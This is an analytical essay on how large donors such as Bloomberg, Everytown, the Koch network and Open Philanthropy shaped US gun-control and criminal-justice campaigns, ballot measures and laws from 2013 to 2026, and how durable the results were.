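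Bloomberg concentrated on the four Democratic senators who had opposed the gun bill. His mayors' group had already spent $12 million on advertising and organising since Newtown, which an adviser called "just a toe in the water", according to WGBH's *Bloomberg Aims His Money at Gun Control Opponents* (2013). The group planned months of ads against Pryor, who was up for re-election in Arkansas in 2014. Bloomberg also wrote to about 1,100 donors in New York, asking them not to give to the four. Some Wall Street donors cancelled a fundraiser for Begich, but New Yorkers had supplied only 7.5% of the four senators' campaign money, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Will Bloomberg’s wrath hurt senators who opposed gun bill?* (2013).

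Winning all four of these votes would still have left the proposal one short, at 59 including Reid. The threat was also weak because the alternative to a Democrat in Arkansas or Alaska was a Republican who opposed gun control at least as strongly, whereas Baca's opponent in a safe Democratic seat was a Democrat who wanted gun control. Pryor could use Bloomberg's hostility to his advantage, and said that he didn't take gun advice from the mayor of New York City.

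Bloomberg himself then weakened the threat by giving $2.5 million in January 2014 to a super PAC that aimed to keep the Senate Democratic, which meant holding seats like Pryor's and Begich's. Both men lost that November. By 2022 Republicans held all four seats, and none of the four Republicans voted for that year's gun law.

### The Colorado recalls

In March 2013 Colorado's Democratic governor, John Hickenlooper, signed laws that extended background checks to private sales and banned large magazines. Gun owners collected signatures to recall legislators who had voted for the laws. On 10 September voters removed two state senators, the first state legislators ever recalled in Colorado. John Morse, the Senate president, lost by 343 votes, and Angela Giron lost by 56% to 44%.

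The senators' side had far more money. Sunlight Foundation's *Did guns beat money in Colorado recalls?* (2013) counts at least $4 million for the senators and $606,000 for the recall side, which got two-thirds of its money from the NRA. But the committees it lists on the senators' side raised only about $3.5 million, and one of them mainly passed money to others, so the ratio may have been closer to five to one than seven to one. Groups on both sides also ran issue ads that they didn't have to report to the state.

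Bloomberg gave $350,000, about a tenth of the reported money, but the NRA told voters that he was dictating Colorado's gun laws. When activists tried to recall a third senator, Evie Hudak, Hickenlooper asked national gun-control groups to stay out. Hudak resigned in November so that Democrats could keep the seat and their narrow majority.

The recalls were weak evidence of what most Coloradans wanted. Turnout was 21% in Morse's district and 36% in Giron's, according to *What The Colorado Recall Doesn't Prove*, an article by the liberal advocacy group Media Matters. Democrats won both seats back in 2014, and the gun laws survived. But the gun-rights activist Jon Caldara had said the aim was to send "a wave of fear" through state legislators across the country, according to WHYY's *Here’s why politicians sway to the NRA*. Nobody has measured how many legislators the recalls deterred, but they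 showed that a few thousand committed voters could make a credible threat for much less money than Bloomberg had been spending.

### What volunteers added

Few people voted mainly on gun control. Pia Carusone, who ran a group founded by the former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, told WGBH in April 2013 that there had never been a movement of people who voted mainly on gun safety. The cause also had little money. In 2012 the six largest gun-rights groups took in about $301 million, while six major gun-control groups took in just over $16 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Decades old gun control debate reshaped by new advocacy groups*.

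The most promising source of members was Moms Demand Action, which Shannon Watts had started on Facebook in response to Newtown. Watts had 75 Facebook friends and no background in politics, but the page soon had tens of thousands of followers. In *These Women Are the NRA's Worst Nightmare* (2014), the political scientist Kristin Goss partly attributed this growth to social media, which gave people who wanted gun control a place to meet, as gun owners had always had in shops, shows and shooting ranges. But by the summer of 2013, Moms Demand Action was struggling to pay for national and regional leaders.

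It announced a merger with Mayors Against Illegal Guns that December, and the combined organisation launched as Everytown for Gun Safety in April 2014. Bloomberg planned to spend $50 million that year, about three times what the six gun-control groups had raised in 2012. In its launch statement, Everytown (2014) promised to keep lobbying Congress but also to work in state legislatures and state elections and to put pressure on companies, with field staff in more than a dozen states. Its action fund spent little on federal candidates that year. Ballotpedia lists about $387,000 in independent expenditures, some of it supporting Republicans such as Senator Susan Collins of Maine.

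Volunteers let Everytown reach legislators through their own constituents, which Bloomberg's ads couldn't do. It is harder for a state senator to dismiss a mother from the district who comes to every hearing than it was for Pryor to dismiss a New York mayor. Volunteers could also keep working between elections, including against bills to loosen gun laws. Some ran for office, and Everytown counted 18 who won in 2021 alone.

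Their effect on other people's votes is less certain. Moms Demand Action's *Fast Facts on Everytown’s 2018 Electoral Strategy* (2018) reports more than 1.2 million conversations with voters that year, but such contact late in a general election probably does more to turn out supporters than to change minds.

Some activists think Bloomberg's money limited what volunteers could do. Micah Sifry, who writes about political organising, argues in The Connector's *And We Are Not Saved* that one donor's preferences had left the movement with a single strategy of cautious lobbying and elections. Before the merger, Moms Demand Action had organised boycotts of shops. After a gunman killed shoppers at a Texas Walmart in 2019, Everytown discouraged its members from joining protests against the company. Everytown also had volunteers sign an agreement not to disparage the organisation.

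Everytown replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Michael Bloomberg and the Gun-Violence Prevention Movement* (2022) that Bloomberg supplied no more than a quarter of its revenue and that it had 800,000 donors. Two years earlier it had put his share at about a third. If both figures are right, Everytown was becoming less dependent on him, to an extent that Steyer's NextGen never matched. Everytown's president, John Feinblatt, also defended its moderation by pointing out that a gun bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

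### Three background-check measures

Everytown copied the marriage campaign's state-by-state approach. Ballot measures were an obvious place to start because polls often showed that more than 80% of the public supported background checks. A bill to require them had died in the Washington state House in 2013. That same year, legislatures in Nevada and Maine had passed bills that Republican governors vetoed, according to Fortune's *4 States to Weigh Tougher Gun Control in Nov. 8 Election* (2016).

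All three measures required private sellers to use a licensed dealer, who would run a background check on the buyer. The measures also covered many loans and gifts of guns, with exceptions for close relatives and some hunting and shooting.

| | Washington, 2014 | Nevada, 2016 | Maine, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in favour | 59.3% | 50.45% | 48.2% |
| Margin in votes | over 300,000 | 9,899 | −27,387 |
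| Raised in support | about $10 million | $19.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Raised in opposition | about $0.5 million (NRA only) | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Support money per vote cast | about $5 | $18 | $10 |
| Opposition money per vote cast | about $0.25 | $6 | $1.70 |

The Nevada and Maine totals come from campaign filings compiled in Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)* and *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. Everytown provided 76% of the supporters' money in Nevada and 72% in Maine. Washington's campaign had more local money, including large gifts from Seattle-area technology billionaires such as Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer.

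Washington was the easiest of the three states because it is more Democratic and the NRA spent little there. Nevada and Maine are a closer match because they voted on the same day and were politically similar. Hillary Clinton won between 51% and 52% of the votes cast for her or Donald Trump in each state. The background-check measure fell about one point short of that share in Nevada and more than three points short in Maine.

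### Why Nevada passed its measure and Maine didn't

Spending ratios don't explain the different results in Maine and Nevada. Maine's supporters outraised their opponents by nearly six to one and lost, while Nevada's outraised theirs by three to one and won. Nevada's supporters spent almost twice as much per vote cast as Maine's supporters, but Nevada's opponents spent more than three times as much per vote as Maine's opponents.

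Geography does more to explain the different results in Nevada and Maine. Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, was the only one of Nevada's 17 counties to approve the measure, according to the Las Vegas Sun, but nearly three-quarters of Nevadans live there. In Maine, the measure did best in Cumberland County, which contains Portland and gave it 64% of the vote, but only about a fifth of the state's people live there. Piscataquis County, in the rural interior, gave it 27%.

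Opponents of the Maine measure also had an organisation ready. In 2014 the Sportsman's Alliance of Maine had helped defeat a ballot measure to restrict bear hunting, by 53% to 47%. Two years later it told many of the same voters that the gun measure could make it a crime to lend a rifle to a neighbour. Mark Brewer, a political scientist at the University of Maine, thought many people would have supported a measure limited to sales. Nevada's measure passed with similar wording, so the wording alone can't explain why Maine's failed, but it probably lost more votes in Maine, where hunters often lend each other guns.

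In Maine, polls showed support falling from 66% in March to 61% in September and 52% in late October, while opposition rose from 26% to 43%. In Nevada, polls before the election had shown support of around 61%. Some of the early support may have come from people who misunderstood the question. In a national survey that January, Yale researchers found that 41% of Americans thought federal law already required checks on every gun sale. A Maine sheriff made much the same claim in a television ad against the measure, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016).

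The Nevada and Maine results were only 2.25 points apart, so small differences could have decided whether each measure passed. A switch of fewer than 5,000 votes would have defeated the Nevada measure. That is well within the usual effect of a ballot campaign, so Everytown's money could easily have made the difference there. Without it, there might not have been a vote, since gathering signatures is expensive and cost $572,000 in Maine.

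The polls were the most misleading evidence for a donor choosing where to campaign. Both measures lost more than 10 points from seemingly safe starts of 61% and 66% once voters heard from the other side.

### The Nevada law that nobody enforced

The victory in Nevada had no practical effect for more than three years because of how the campaign had written the measure. Dealers in Nevada normally ran background checks through a state office. The measure required them to send checks on private sales to the FBI and expressly barred them from using the state office. In December 2016 the FBI refused to run the checks, saying that a state law couldn't dictate how the bureau used federal resources. Nevada's attorney general, Adam Laxalt, a Republican who had opposed the measure, then declared it unenforceable.

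Supporters could have foreseen this, because an official fiscal note on the measure had said that Nevada would need to reach a new agreement with the FBI. A Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary, reprinted in NRA-ILA's *Nevada Background Check Supporters Like Wolfson Still Refuse to Admit Question 1* (2017), said that the campaign should have spent more of its nearly $20 million on a lawyer who could write an enforceable law. This criticism was fair, though the NRA had its own reasons to publicise it.

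The campaign sued the governor and attorney general in October 2017. A judge dismissed the case in August 2018, partly because the two officials had tried to negotiate with the FBI. The legislature couldn't quickly correct the mistake either, because Nevada's constitution bars amending a successful initiative for three years.

Nevada was one of the states where Everytown spent heavily in the 2018 elections, and Democrats won the offices of governor and attorney general. Those wins led to a solution in February 2019, when the legislature passed a replacement, Senate Bill 143, which sent the checks to the state office. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The bill took effect on 2 January 2020, once the three years had passed.

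Everytown had therefore won a ballot measure but needed a second, partisan victory to get the policy, so $19.8 million understates what the law cost. The public vote still helped, because it gave the new governor, Steve Sisolak, a good argument for acting in his first weeks. Sisolak said that the voters had made their wishes clear and that the state had ignored them for 829 days.

### Whether Bloomberg's name helped his opponents

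Opponents attacked Bloomberg almost everywhere he spent money. After the Colorado recalls, the NRA said voters had defied the "social engineering agendas of anti-gun billionaires". In Maine it named its campaign committee "Don't NYC My Maine Gun Rights". Some Democrats agreed. Jeff McCabe, the majority leader in Maine's House, accused Bloomberg's allies of "purchasing themselves a ballot question".

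In Maine, the attack on Bloomberg's money may have affected the result. The measure would have passed if about 14,000 voters had switched sides, and Brewer thought that opponents had succeeded in drawing attention to Bloomberg's money without mentioning the NRA's. But David Farmer, who managed the campaign for the measure, gave more weight to the national mood that elected Trump, and said that the gun lobby would have found another argument without the wording on loans.

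The Colorado recalls suggest that giving less wouldn't have protected Bloomberg's allies. The recall campaign cast him as the villain even though other people gave at least nine-tenths of the reported money on the senators' side. In California and Illinois, he was by far the biggest spender and his candidates won easily. The attack probably works best where voters already see gun control as something city people want to impose on them. In those places, a donor needs local people to make the case, and local money if possible, as Washington's campaign had.

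No study has separated the effect of Bloomberg's name from other factors in these campaigns. On the available evidence, his name hurt the campaigns in rural states, but less than his money helped them. The NRA would have opposed background checks no matter who funded the campaigns, and most of the campaigns would have had much less money without Everytown.

### The 2018 midterms and Virginia

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and some of the surviving students organised a national march. Everytown said it spent $30 million on the elections that November, including more than $20 million in ten state races and more than $8 million in 16 races for Congress. *Gun Control Groups Spent $2.4 Million More Than the NRA in Midterm* (Corbett, 2018) puts the NRA's spending at about $10 million, down from more than $55 million on federal elections in 2016.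 That comparison exaggerates the NRA's decline, because 2016 was a presidential year.

Everytown's candidates won 83% of the 66 federal races in which it made endorsements, and Democrats won 15 of the 16 congressional races on its spending list. Like other win rates from wave elections, these figures don't measure impact. The best case for impact is Lucy McBath's win over a Republican incumbent in the Atlanta suburbs by about one point. McBath was a Moms Demand Action volunteer whose teenage son had died in a shooting. Early the next year, the new House passed a universal background-check bill, but the Senate never voted on it.

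State governments were more promising because a party with a bare majority could pass a law. In May 2019 a gunman killed 12 people in Virginia Beach, and Virginia's Republican legislature ended a special session on guns after about 90 minutes without passing anything. Everytown spent about $2.5 million on that autumn's legislative elections, several times what the NRA reported spending in its home state. Democrats won both chambers. In 2020 they passed background checks for all gun sales and a red-flag law, which lets a court temporarily remove guns from someone it considers dangerous.

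Virginia is one of the clearest cases of an election leading directly to gun laws, but Everytown's share of the credit is much less clear. Virginia's suburbs had been moving towards Democrats for years, Trump was unpopular there, and a federal court had ordered new district lines that helped Democrats in the lower house. A proposed ban on assault weapons failed in 2020 because several Democratic senators opposed it.

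Feinblatt promised to use the "playbook we developed in Virginia" elsewhere, and Everytown pledged $60 million for the 2020 elections. About $20 million of that was for Arizona, Iowa, Minnesota, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Texas. Democrats didn't gain control of a legislative chamber in any of those states. This suggests that Everytown's methods weren't enough unless a state was already moving toward the Democrats, as Virginia was.

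### The 2022 federal law

In May 2022, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which Everytown calls the first major federal gun-safety law in nearly 26 years. All 50 Democratic senators and 15 Republicans voted for it, compared with four Republicans for the 2013 proposal.

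The law was more modest than what Everytown had wanted in 2013. It added checks on buyers under 21, widened the definition of a gun dealer, and extended a ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence. It also paid for mental health services and state crisis programmes, including red-flag laws. It did not require background checks on all private sales.

Everytown announced $400,000 of advertising to support a deal, which was too little to explain 15 Republican votes. The election calendar may explain more of them, since four of the 15 were retiring and only two others faced voters that year. Years of organising may still have helped by making gun control a normal position for every Democratic senator and by giving Republicans a bill they could accept. Everytown was also willing to settle for a narrow bill. Left-wing activists disliked this, but nothing could pass the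 Senate without Republican votes.

### Money, shootings, suburbs and the NRA

Mass shootings clearly affected when politicians acted. The Senate vote of 2013 followed Newtown, and the law of 2022 followed Uvalde. After Parkland, the governor of Republican-controlled Florida signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. But shootings don't reliably lead to stricter laws. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in 2020 that a mass shooting in a state led to 15% more gun bills in its legislature. In Republican-controlled legislatures, it increased the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions by 75%. The study found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic-controlled legislatures.

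Party control therefore strongly influenced how legislatures responded to a shooting, and control changed in places such as Virginia as suburban voters moved towards Democrats. Gun policy may have contributed to that shift. In 2018 exit polls, about one voter in ten named it as the most important issue, and most of them voted Democratic. But suburban voters had many other reasons to leave Trump's party.

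The NRA's troubles began after some of Everytown's successes. In 2019 its leaders fought publicly over money, and New York's attorney general began investigating them. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in 2021, but a judge dismissed the case. Its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, resigned in 2024 shortly before a jury found that he had misspent millions of dollars. Bloomberg's money may have contributed slightly to these troubles, because Everytown had helped launch The Trace, a news outlet whose 2019 investigation with The New Yorker drew attention to the NRA's finances. The Trace says that donors have no influence over its coverage.

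Gun owners kept their power in Republican states even as the NRA weakened. The number of states that let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit rose from four in 2012 to 29 by 2024. Bloomberg's spending looks most important in closely divided or Democratic-leaning states, where it paid for campaigns and organisers that were ready when voters or a new majority gave them an opening. It did much less to change Republican states or the makeup of Congress.

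### What has lasted

On 23 June 2022, the day the Senate passed the federal law, the Supreme Court decided *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. By six votes to three, the justices struck down New York's strict limits on carrying handguns and ruled that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. The ruling put many state laws at risk, however they had been passed.

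In 2016, Everytown outspent the NRA on ballot measures, while the NRA put much of its money into electing Trump. Trump then appointed three of the six justices in the *Bruen* majority. The NRA's spending was only one of many things that could have decided a close presidential election, but gun-rights supporters gained more from Trump's victory than they lost on the Nevada ballot measure.

So far, the ruling has weakened gun laws less than their supporters feared. In 2024 the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold a federal ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders. But in July 2025 a federal appeals panel ruled against California's background checks for ammunition, which voters had approved in 2016. The state asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

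Since 2025 the Trump administration has reversed much of what depended on federal officials or money. It closed the White House office on gun violence, revived a process for restoring gun rights to people with criminal convictions, and cancelled about $1 billion in school mental health grants funded by the 2022 law. Congress also ended a $200 tax on silencers. The criminal offenses the 2022 law created and its checks on younger buyers are harder to remove because only Congress can repeal them.

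State laws have mostly fared better. Virginia's laws survived the election of a Republican governor in 2021 because Democrats in the state Senate blocked repeal. Colorado voters recalled two state senators over gun laws in 2013, but in 2025 the state passed a much stricter law that requires training before people can buy many semi-automatic guns.

Opinion in Maine also shifted toward gun control. In October 2023 a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston, and the next year the legislature extended background checks to gun shows and advertised private sales. This was close to the narrower proposal Brewer thought voters would have accepted in 2016. In November 2025 about 63% of voters approved a red-flag law, although the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, opposed it. The Maine Secretary of State (2025) counted 492,008 ballots, far fewer than in 2016, so the two electorates weren't the same. But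 turnout alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference between the two votes, and the Lewiston shooting is the most obvious cause.

The Democratic wave of November 2026 has made repeal of gun laws less likely in states where the party gained power. Courts could still strike those laws down, and a national background-check law would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

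## Criminal-justice reform through laws and ballot measures

Donors who wanted fewer Americans in prison found many Republican allies, unlike Steyer and Bloomberg. Between 2014 and 2020, these donors helped pass a federal law and several state ballot measures, usually by wide margins. The federal law is still in force, but California's voters partly reversed one of the best-known ballot measures, Florida's legislature narrowed another, and Oregon's legislature undid the main part of a third.

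### The left-right alliance

Conservatives had begun working on the issue years earlier. National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice* describes how centrist organisations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts financed reformers and helped them with policy details. In 2010 a Texas think tank started Right on Crime, a campaign meant to give reform credibility as a conservative cause. Republican politicians had spent decades accusing opponents of being soft on crime, so they needed other conservatives to assure them that supporting shorter sentences was politically safe.

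In February 2015 the two sides set up a joint organisation, the Coalition for Public Safety. Its launch statement, *Leading Conservative, Progressive Groups Join Forces to Launch Nation’s Largest Coalition* (2015), names four funders: Koch Industries, the company of the conservative donors Charles and David Koch; the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife, Laura; the Ford Foundation; and the MacArthur Foundation. The members included the ACLU and Americans for Tax Reform, which disagree on most other issues.

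The coalition itself had a small budget. The Hill's *Kochs, liberal groups team up on criminal justice reform* reported that it would spend more than $5 million, and *Dangerous Bedfellows* (Steinzor, 2016) put its annual budget at $2 million. George Soros's Open Society foundation separately gave the ACLU $50 million to reduce incarceration. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mostly funded progressive groups but also paid for work on the right. It recommended $200,000 for the American Conservative Union's justice reform centre in 2016, and another $212,000 in August 2018 to win over conservatives in Congress, the states and the party's base.

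Polls showed broad support for reform while crime was at a 20-year low, according to WRAL. Liberals objected to racial disparities and conservatives often objected to the cost, so they could support the same bill for different reasons, but both had to make concessions. Dagan and Teles warned in *Unlikely Allies in Prison Reform* that liberals might have to accept electronic monitoring, and conservatives much more public spending on parole and rehabilitation.

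### How the First Step Act passed

A federal sentencing bill stalled under Barack Obama, partly because some conservatives also wanted to make prosecutors prove criminal intent in more cases. Obama's administration thought this would protect corporate offenders. The next attempt, the First Step Act, left out the intent requirement. The version that passed the House in May 2018 also left out shorter sentences and dealt only with prison conditions and programmes. The ACLU and other civil rights groups opposed it until senators added sentencing changes.

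President Donald Trump, who had campaigned on law and order, was the hardest person to persuade. CNN (2018) reported that he had worried for weeks about Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who raped a woman while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. Republicans had used the case against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in the 1988 presidential election.

Time reports that several people lobbied Trump. His son-in-law, Jared Kushner, whose father had been in federal prison, led the effort inside the White House. The celebrity Kim Kardashian West persuaded Trump to free Alice Johnson, a grandmother serving life for a first drug offence, and the warm public response gave supporters an answer to the Horton case. Matt Schlapp, who chaired the American Conservative Union, told Trump that Republican governors had cut crime and prison numbers at the same time.

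Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, wanted 60 votes and support from law enforcement before scheduling a vote on the First Step Act. The bill's backers had more than 80 votes, but McConnell still waited until Trump asked for action and Kushner made a last appeal. Winning police support required concessions. The Marshall Project's *What's Really in the First Step Act?* (2018) explains that the shorter mandatory sentences would not apply to people already in prison, because retroactivity was a sticking point for some police groups whose endorsement was crucial to winning Trump over. The bill also barred people convicted of dozens of listed crimes from earning time towards early release.

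The Senate passed the First Step Act by 87 votes to 12 on 18 December 2018. All 12 opponents were Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate approves bipartisan criminal justice overhaul* (2018). The House passed it two days later by 358 to 36. Politico's *House clears Trump-backed criminal justice reform* (2018) credits the bill's passage to a year of intense lobbying by Jared Kushner, Kim Kardashian, the ACLU, the Koch network and members of both parties.

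Donors can plausibly claim some credit for the conservative groups, police contacts and drafted policies that were ready when Kushner needed them, but not for his family history or Kardashian's interest in Alice Johnson. Open Philanthropy's grants to Schlapp's organisation were tiny compared with most political budgets, but they supported people a Republican president would listen to. It is unknown whether Schlapp would have made the same case without the grants, though the American Conservative Union had supported reform before it received them.

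### What the law has done to sentences

The biggest reductions went to people sentenced for crack cocaine before August 2010, when Congress narrowed the gap between penalties for crack and powder cocaine. The First Step Act let them ask a court to apply the newer penalties. By September 2021 judges had granted 4,226 reductions, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act of 2018 Resentencing Provisions Retroactivity Data Report* (2022). The Marshall Project had expected nearly 2,600 prisoners to benefit. About 92% of the recipients were Black. In the 2,858 cases where the new length was known, the average sentence fell by 72 months, from 282 to 209 after rounding. Those reductions total about 17,000 years of imprisonment, although some of those people would have left prison early anyway.

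The effect on most other prisoners has been modest. *Time Sentenced and Time Served* (Bhati 2024) estimates that people released under the act in 2023 served 82.1% of their terms, compared with 89.7% for similar people released earlier. The difference is about five months on a five-year sentence. Only 8% left prison at least a year sooner.

People released under the act have also been rearrested or returned to prison less often than people released earlier with similar risk scores and a similar time since release. Bhati (2024), in *First Step Act*, puts the rate at 9.7%, against an estimated 21.5% for the earlier group. Little of that gap can safely be credited to the act, because the pandemic disrupted policing and courts during the period and the two groups may differ in ways that risk scores don't measure.

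Enforcement has been patchy. The GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the Bureau of Prisons generally applied prisoners' earned credits towards supervised release, but did not apply all their credits towards halfway houses and home confinement. The bureau also lacked accurate records of who had taken part in programmes. The Justice Department's duty to report on the act each year expired in 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by March 2026.

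The First Step Act has survived politically, however. Ron DeSantis promised to repeal it when he ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, but he lost to Donald Trump, who had signed it. The act affects only federal prisons, which hold about one in eight American prisoners, so reducing the rest of the prison population required changing state law.

### California's Propositions 47 and 36

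In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce prison overcrowding. Proposition 47, which voters passed in November 2014, made drug possession and most thefts of up to $950 misdemeanours instead of possible felonies. People already serving felony sentences for those crimes could ask for shorter ones. The state had to spend the savings on drug and mental health treatment, schools and victims' services.

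Supporters raised about $11 million and opponents about $500,000. Soros's Open Society Policy Center and B. Wayne Hughes Jr., a Republican businessman, each gave more than $1 million. Newt Gingrich, the former Republican speaker of the House, endorsed the measure, but most of the state's prosecutors and police chiefs opposed it. It passed with 59.6% of the vote.

Mia Bird and colleagues at the Public Policy Institute of California found in 2018 that Proposition 47 hadn't increased violent crime but had probably increased thefts, which were about 9% higher than data from similar states would predict. People released after serving time for the affected offences were slightly less likely to be convicted again within two years, though part of that could reflect fewer arrests rather than less crime. Bradley Bartos and Charis Kubrin, who also compared California with a weighted mix of other states,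 found a moderate rise in theft, but the rise disappeared under some reasonable changes to their method. Overall, Proposition 47 seems to have reduced incarceration and somewhat increased theft. By its tenth year it had also freed more than $800 million for treatment and other services.

Police, prosecutors and retailers tried to reverse parts of California's Proposition 47 in 2020 with Proposition 20, which 62% of voters rejected. They tried again four years later with Proposition 36, which 68% approved. Walmart, Target and Home Depot gave millions to the campaign for Proposition 36, which raised about $17 million, more than twice as much as its opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure.

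Proposition 36 lets prosecutors charge theft of any value as a felony if the person has two earlier theft convictions. It also made possessing hard drugs a felony for people with two earlier drug convictions, though a court dismisses the charge if they complete treatment. Much of Proposition 47 survives, since a first offence usually remains a misdemeanour. But Proposition 36 provides no money for treatment and reduces the savings that had been paying for it. In its first six months, only about 15% of the roughly 9,000 people charged with the new drug felony chose treatment.

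Between the two votes, videos of thieves clearing shelves spread widely, shops locked up everyday goods, and fentanyl killed thousands of Californians. Researchers attribute much of the later rise in shoplifting to the pandemic and to police solving fewer thefts, but Proposition 47 was an easier explanation and the one thing voters could change.

### Florida's Amendment 4

In 2016 about 1.6 million Floridians couldn't vote because of a felony conviction, more than a quarter of the national total. To regain the vote, they had to ask the governor for clemency, and only about 3,000 people succeeded between 2011 and 2018. *The Future of Felon Disenfranchisement Reform* (Morse 2021) traces the campaign to change this through donation records, petitions and ballots.

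Desmond Meade, who had a felony conviction himself, led the campaign. Before April 2017 it had raised less than $200,000 and had taken years to collect a fraction of the signatures it needed. Then the ACLU and other donors gave about $4 million, the campaign hired a petition company, and the proposal qualified for the ballot eight days before the deadline. This is unusually good evidence that money made a difference, because the same campaign for the same proposal had been failing without it.

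Donors eventually gave $24 million directly. The ACLU gave the most, followed by groups including the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. The State of Elections blog at William & Mary also lists Open Philanthropy's political fund as a donor. The money came almost entirely from the left, but the amendment needed 60% of the vote in a Republican-run state. The campaign therefore talked about redemption and second chances rather than race, and left people convicted of murder or sexual offences out of the amendment. A Koch-backed group endorsed it, and no committee registered to oppose it.

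In November 2018 the amendment won nearly 65% of the vote, with support from about 40% of Republicans. It cleared the threshold for passage by more than the average effect of a ballot campaign, so the late advertising may not have been decisive, but the money for gathering signatures almost certainly was.

The campaign's most damaging concession was in the amendment's wording, which restored the vote "upon completion of all terms of sentence" and didn't mention fines, court fees or payments to victims. A narrower amendment had done better in focus groups, and the campaign's lawyers told Florida's Supreme Court that people would have to pay those debts before they could vote. In 2019 the legislature wrote that requirement into law on a strict party-line vote, with all Republicans in favor.

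Morse found that about three-quarters of people with felony convictions in the Florida counties studied still owed money, and that most seemed unable to pay. The median felony case had an unpaid balance of $667, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *The Future of Felon Disenfranchisement Reform*. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that Florida couldn't bar people from voting for being too poor to pay, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September. Bloomberg then raised more than $16 million to pay the debts of nearly 32,000 people, or about $500 each. By 2024 about 960,000 Floridians still couldn't vote because of a conviction, most of them because of debt.

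Republican legislators had less to fear than they thought. Most Floridians with felony convictions aren't Black, and those who aren't are more likely to register as Republicans. Few of the people who had regained their rights under an earlier governor voted, only 16% of Black former felons and 12% of others, according to the Miami New Times. *Turnout and Amendment Four* found no sign that the campaign raised turnout in 2018 among the neighbours and housemates of former prisoners.

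### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon's Measure 110 went further than any earlier American law in decriminalizing drugs. From February 2021, people caught with small amounts of heroin, methamphetamine or other drugs faced a $100 fine instead of a criminal charge, and could avoid the fine by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also directed hundreds of millions of dollars in cannabis tax revenue to treatment and other services.

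The political arm of the Drug Policy Alliance, a New York group that Soros had long funded, provided most of the roughly $6 million behind the measure. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, gave $500,000. Opponents raised less than $200,000. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.5% of the vote.

The penalties ended before the services existed. Oregon took until well into 2022 to hand out most of the first two years' treatment money. Few people who received a ticket called the hotline, and ignoring the fine had no real consequence. Fentanyl was spreading through the West Coast's drug supply at the same time, and the state's overdose deaths more than doubled between 2020 and 2023.

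Researchers disagree about how much of that increase the measure caused. The economist Noah Spencer estimated that it led to 182 additional deaths in 2021, a rise of about 23%. Spruha Joshi and colleagues found no link in the first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues showed in 2024 that the apparent effect vanished after they accounted for when fentanyl reached each state. Their explanation is more convincing, since fentanyl had produced similar surges in eastern states where possession was still a crime. But there is also no good evidence that the measure saved lives, as its supporters had promised it would.

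By 2023 polls showed majorities in favour of restoring criminal penalties. Business leaders, including the Nike co-founder Phil Knight, funded a group that threatened to put repeal on the ballot. The Democratic legislature acted first, making possession a misdemeanour again in early 2024 by 51 votes to 7 in the House and 21 to 8 in the Senate. But it kept the treatment funding and encouraged counties to offer treatment instead of prosecution.

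### Why the coalitions won and some of their laws didn't last

| Measure | Vote in favour | Raised in support | Raised in opposition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 47, California, 2014 | 59.6% | about $11 million | about $0.5 million | Voters partly reversed it in 2024 |
| Amendment 4, Florida, 2018 | nearly 65% | $24 million | no registered committee | Legislature narrowed it in 2019 |
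| Measure 110, Oregon, 2020 | 58.5% | about $6 million | under $0.2 million | Legislature restored penalties in 2024 |

None of the three campaigns faced a well-funded opponent. This was partly because they had broad political support, and conservative donors had little reason to fund opposition to a cause that Koch and Gingrich backed. Crime was also low, so few voters or businesses cared enough about sentencing to organise against a change. Winning under those conditions is weak evidence of how people will feel once opponents have money and a grievance. For example, the retailers who funded Proposition 36 had stayed out of the 2014 campaign.

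The national murder rate rose by nearly 30% in 2020. By late 2023, Gallup found that 63% of Americans considered crime an extremely or very serious national problem, the highest share it had recorded, even though violent crime was already falling. In California and Oregon, the reforms lost support while people could see theft and drug use around them, and studies showing that the laws had caused little of it made no political difference.

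The First Step Act remained intact over the same years. Its supporters had won police endorsements by making real concessions, whereas Proposition 47 and Measure 110 passed over the objections of most police and prosecutors, who later led the campaigns to reverse them. A Republican president had signed the act, which made it awkward for his party to attack. Its effects were also hard to see, because releasing a prisoner five months early doesn't visibly change the streets.

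Crime had little to do with the outcome in Florida. The alliance there was broad among voters but not among legislators, and it could not hold Republican lawmakers to what 40% of Republican voters had supported. The legislature could not repeal the amendment because it was part of the constitution, but it could still define the amendment's terms. Oregon's measure was an ordinary statute that legislators could change with a simple majority. California's legislature generally can't undo an initiative by itself, which is one reason Proposition 47 lasted ten years.

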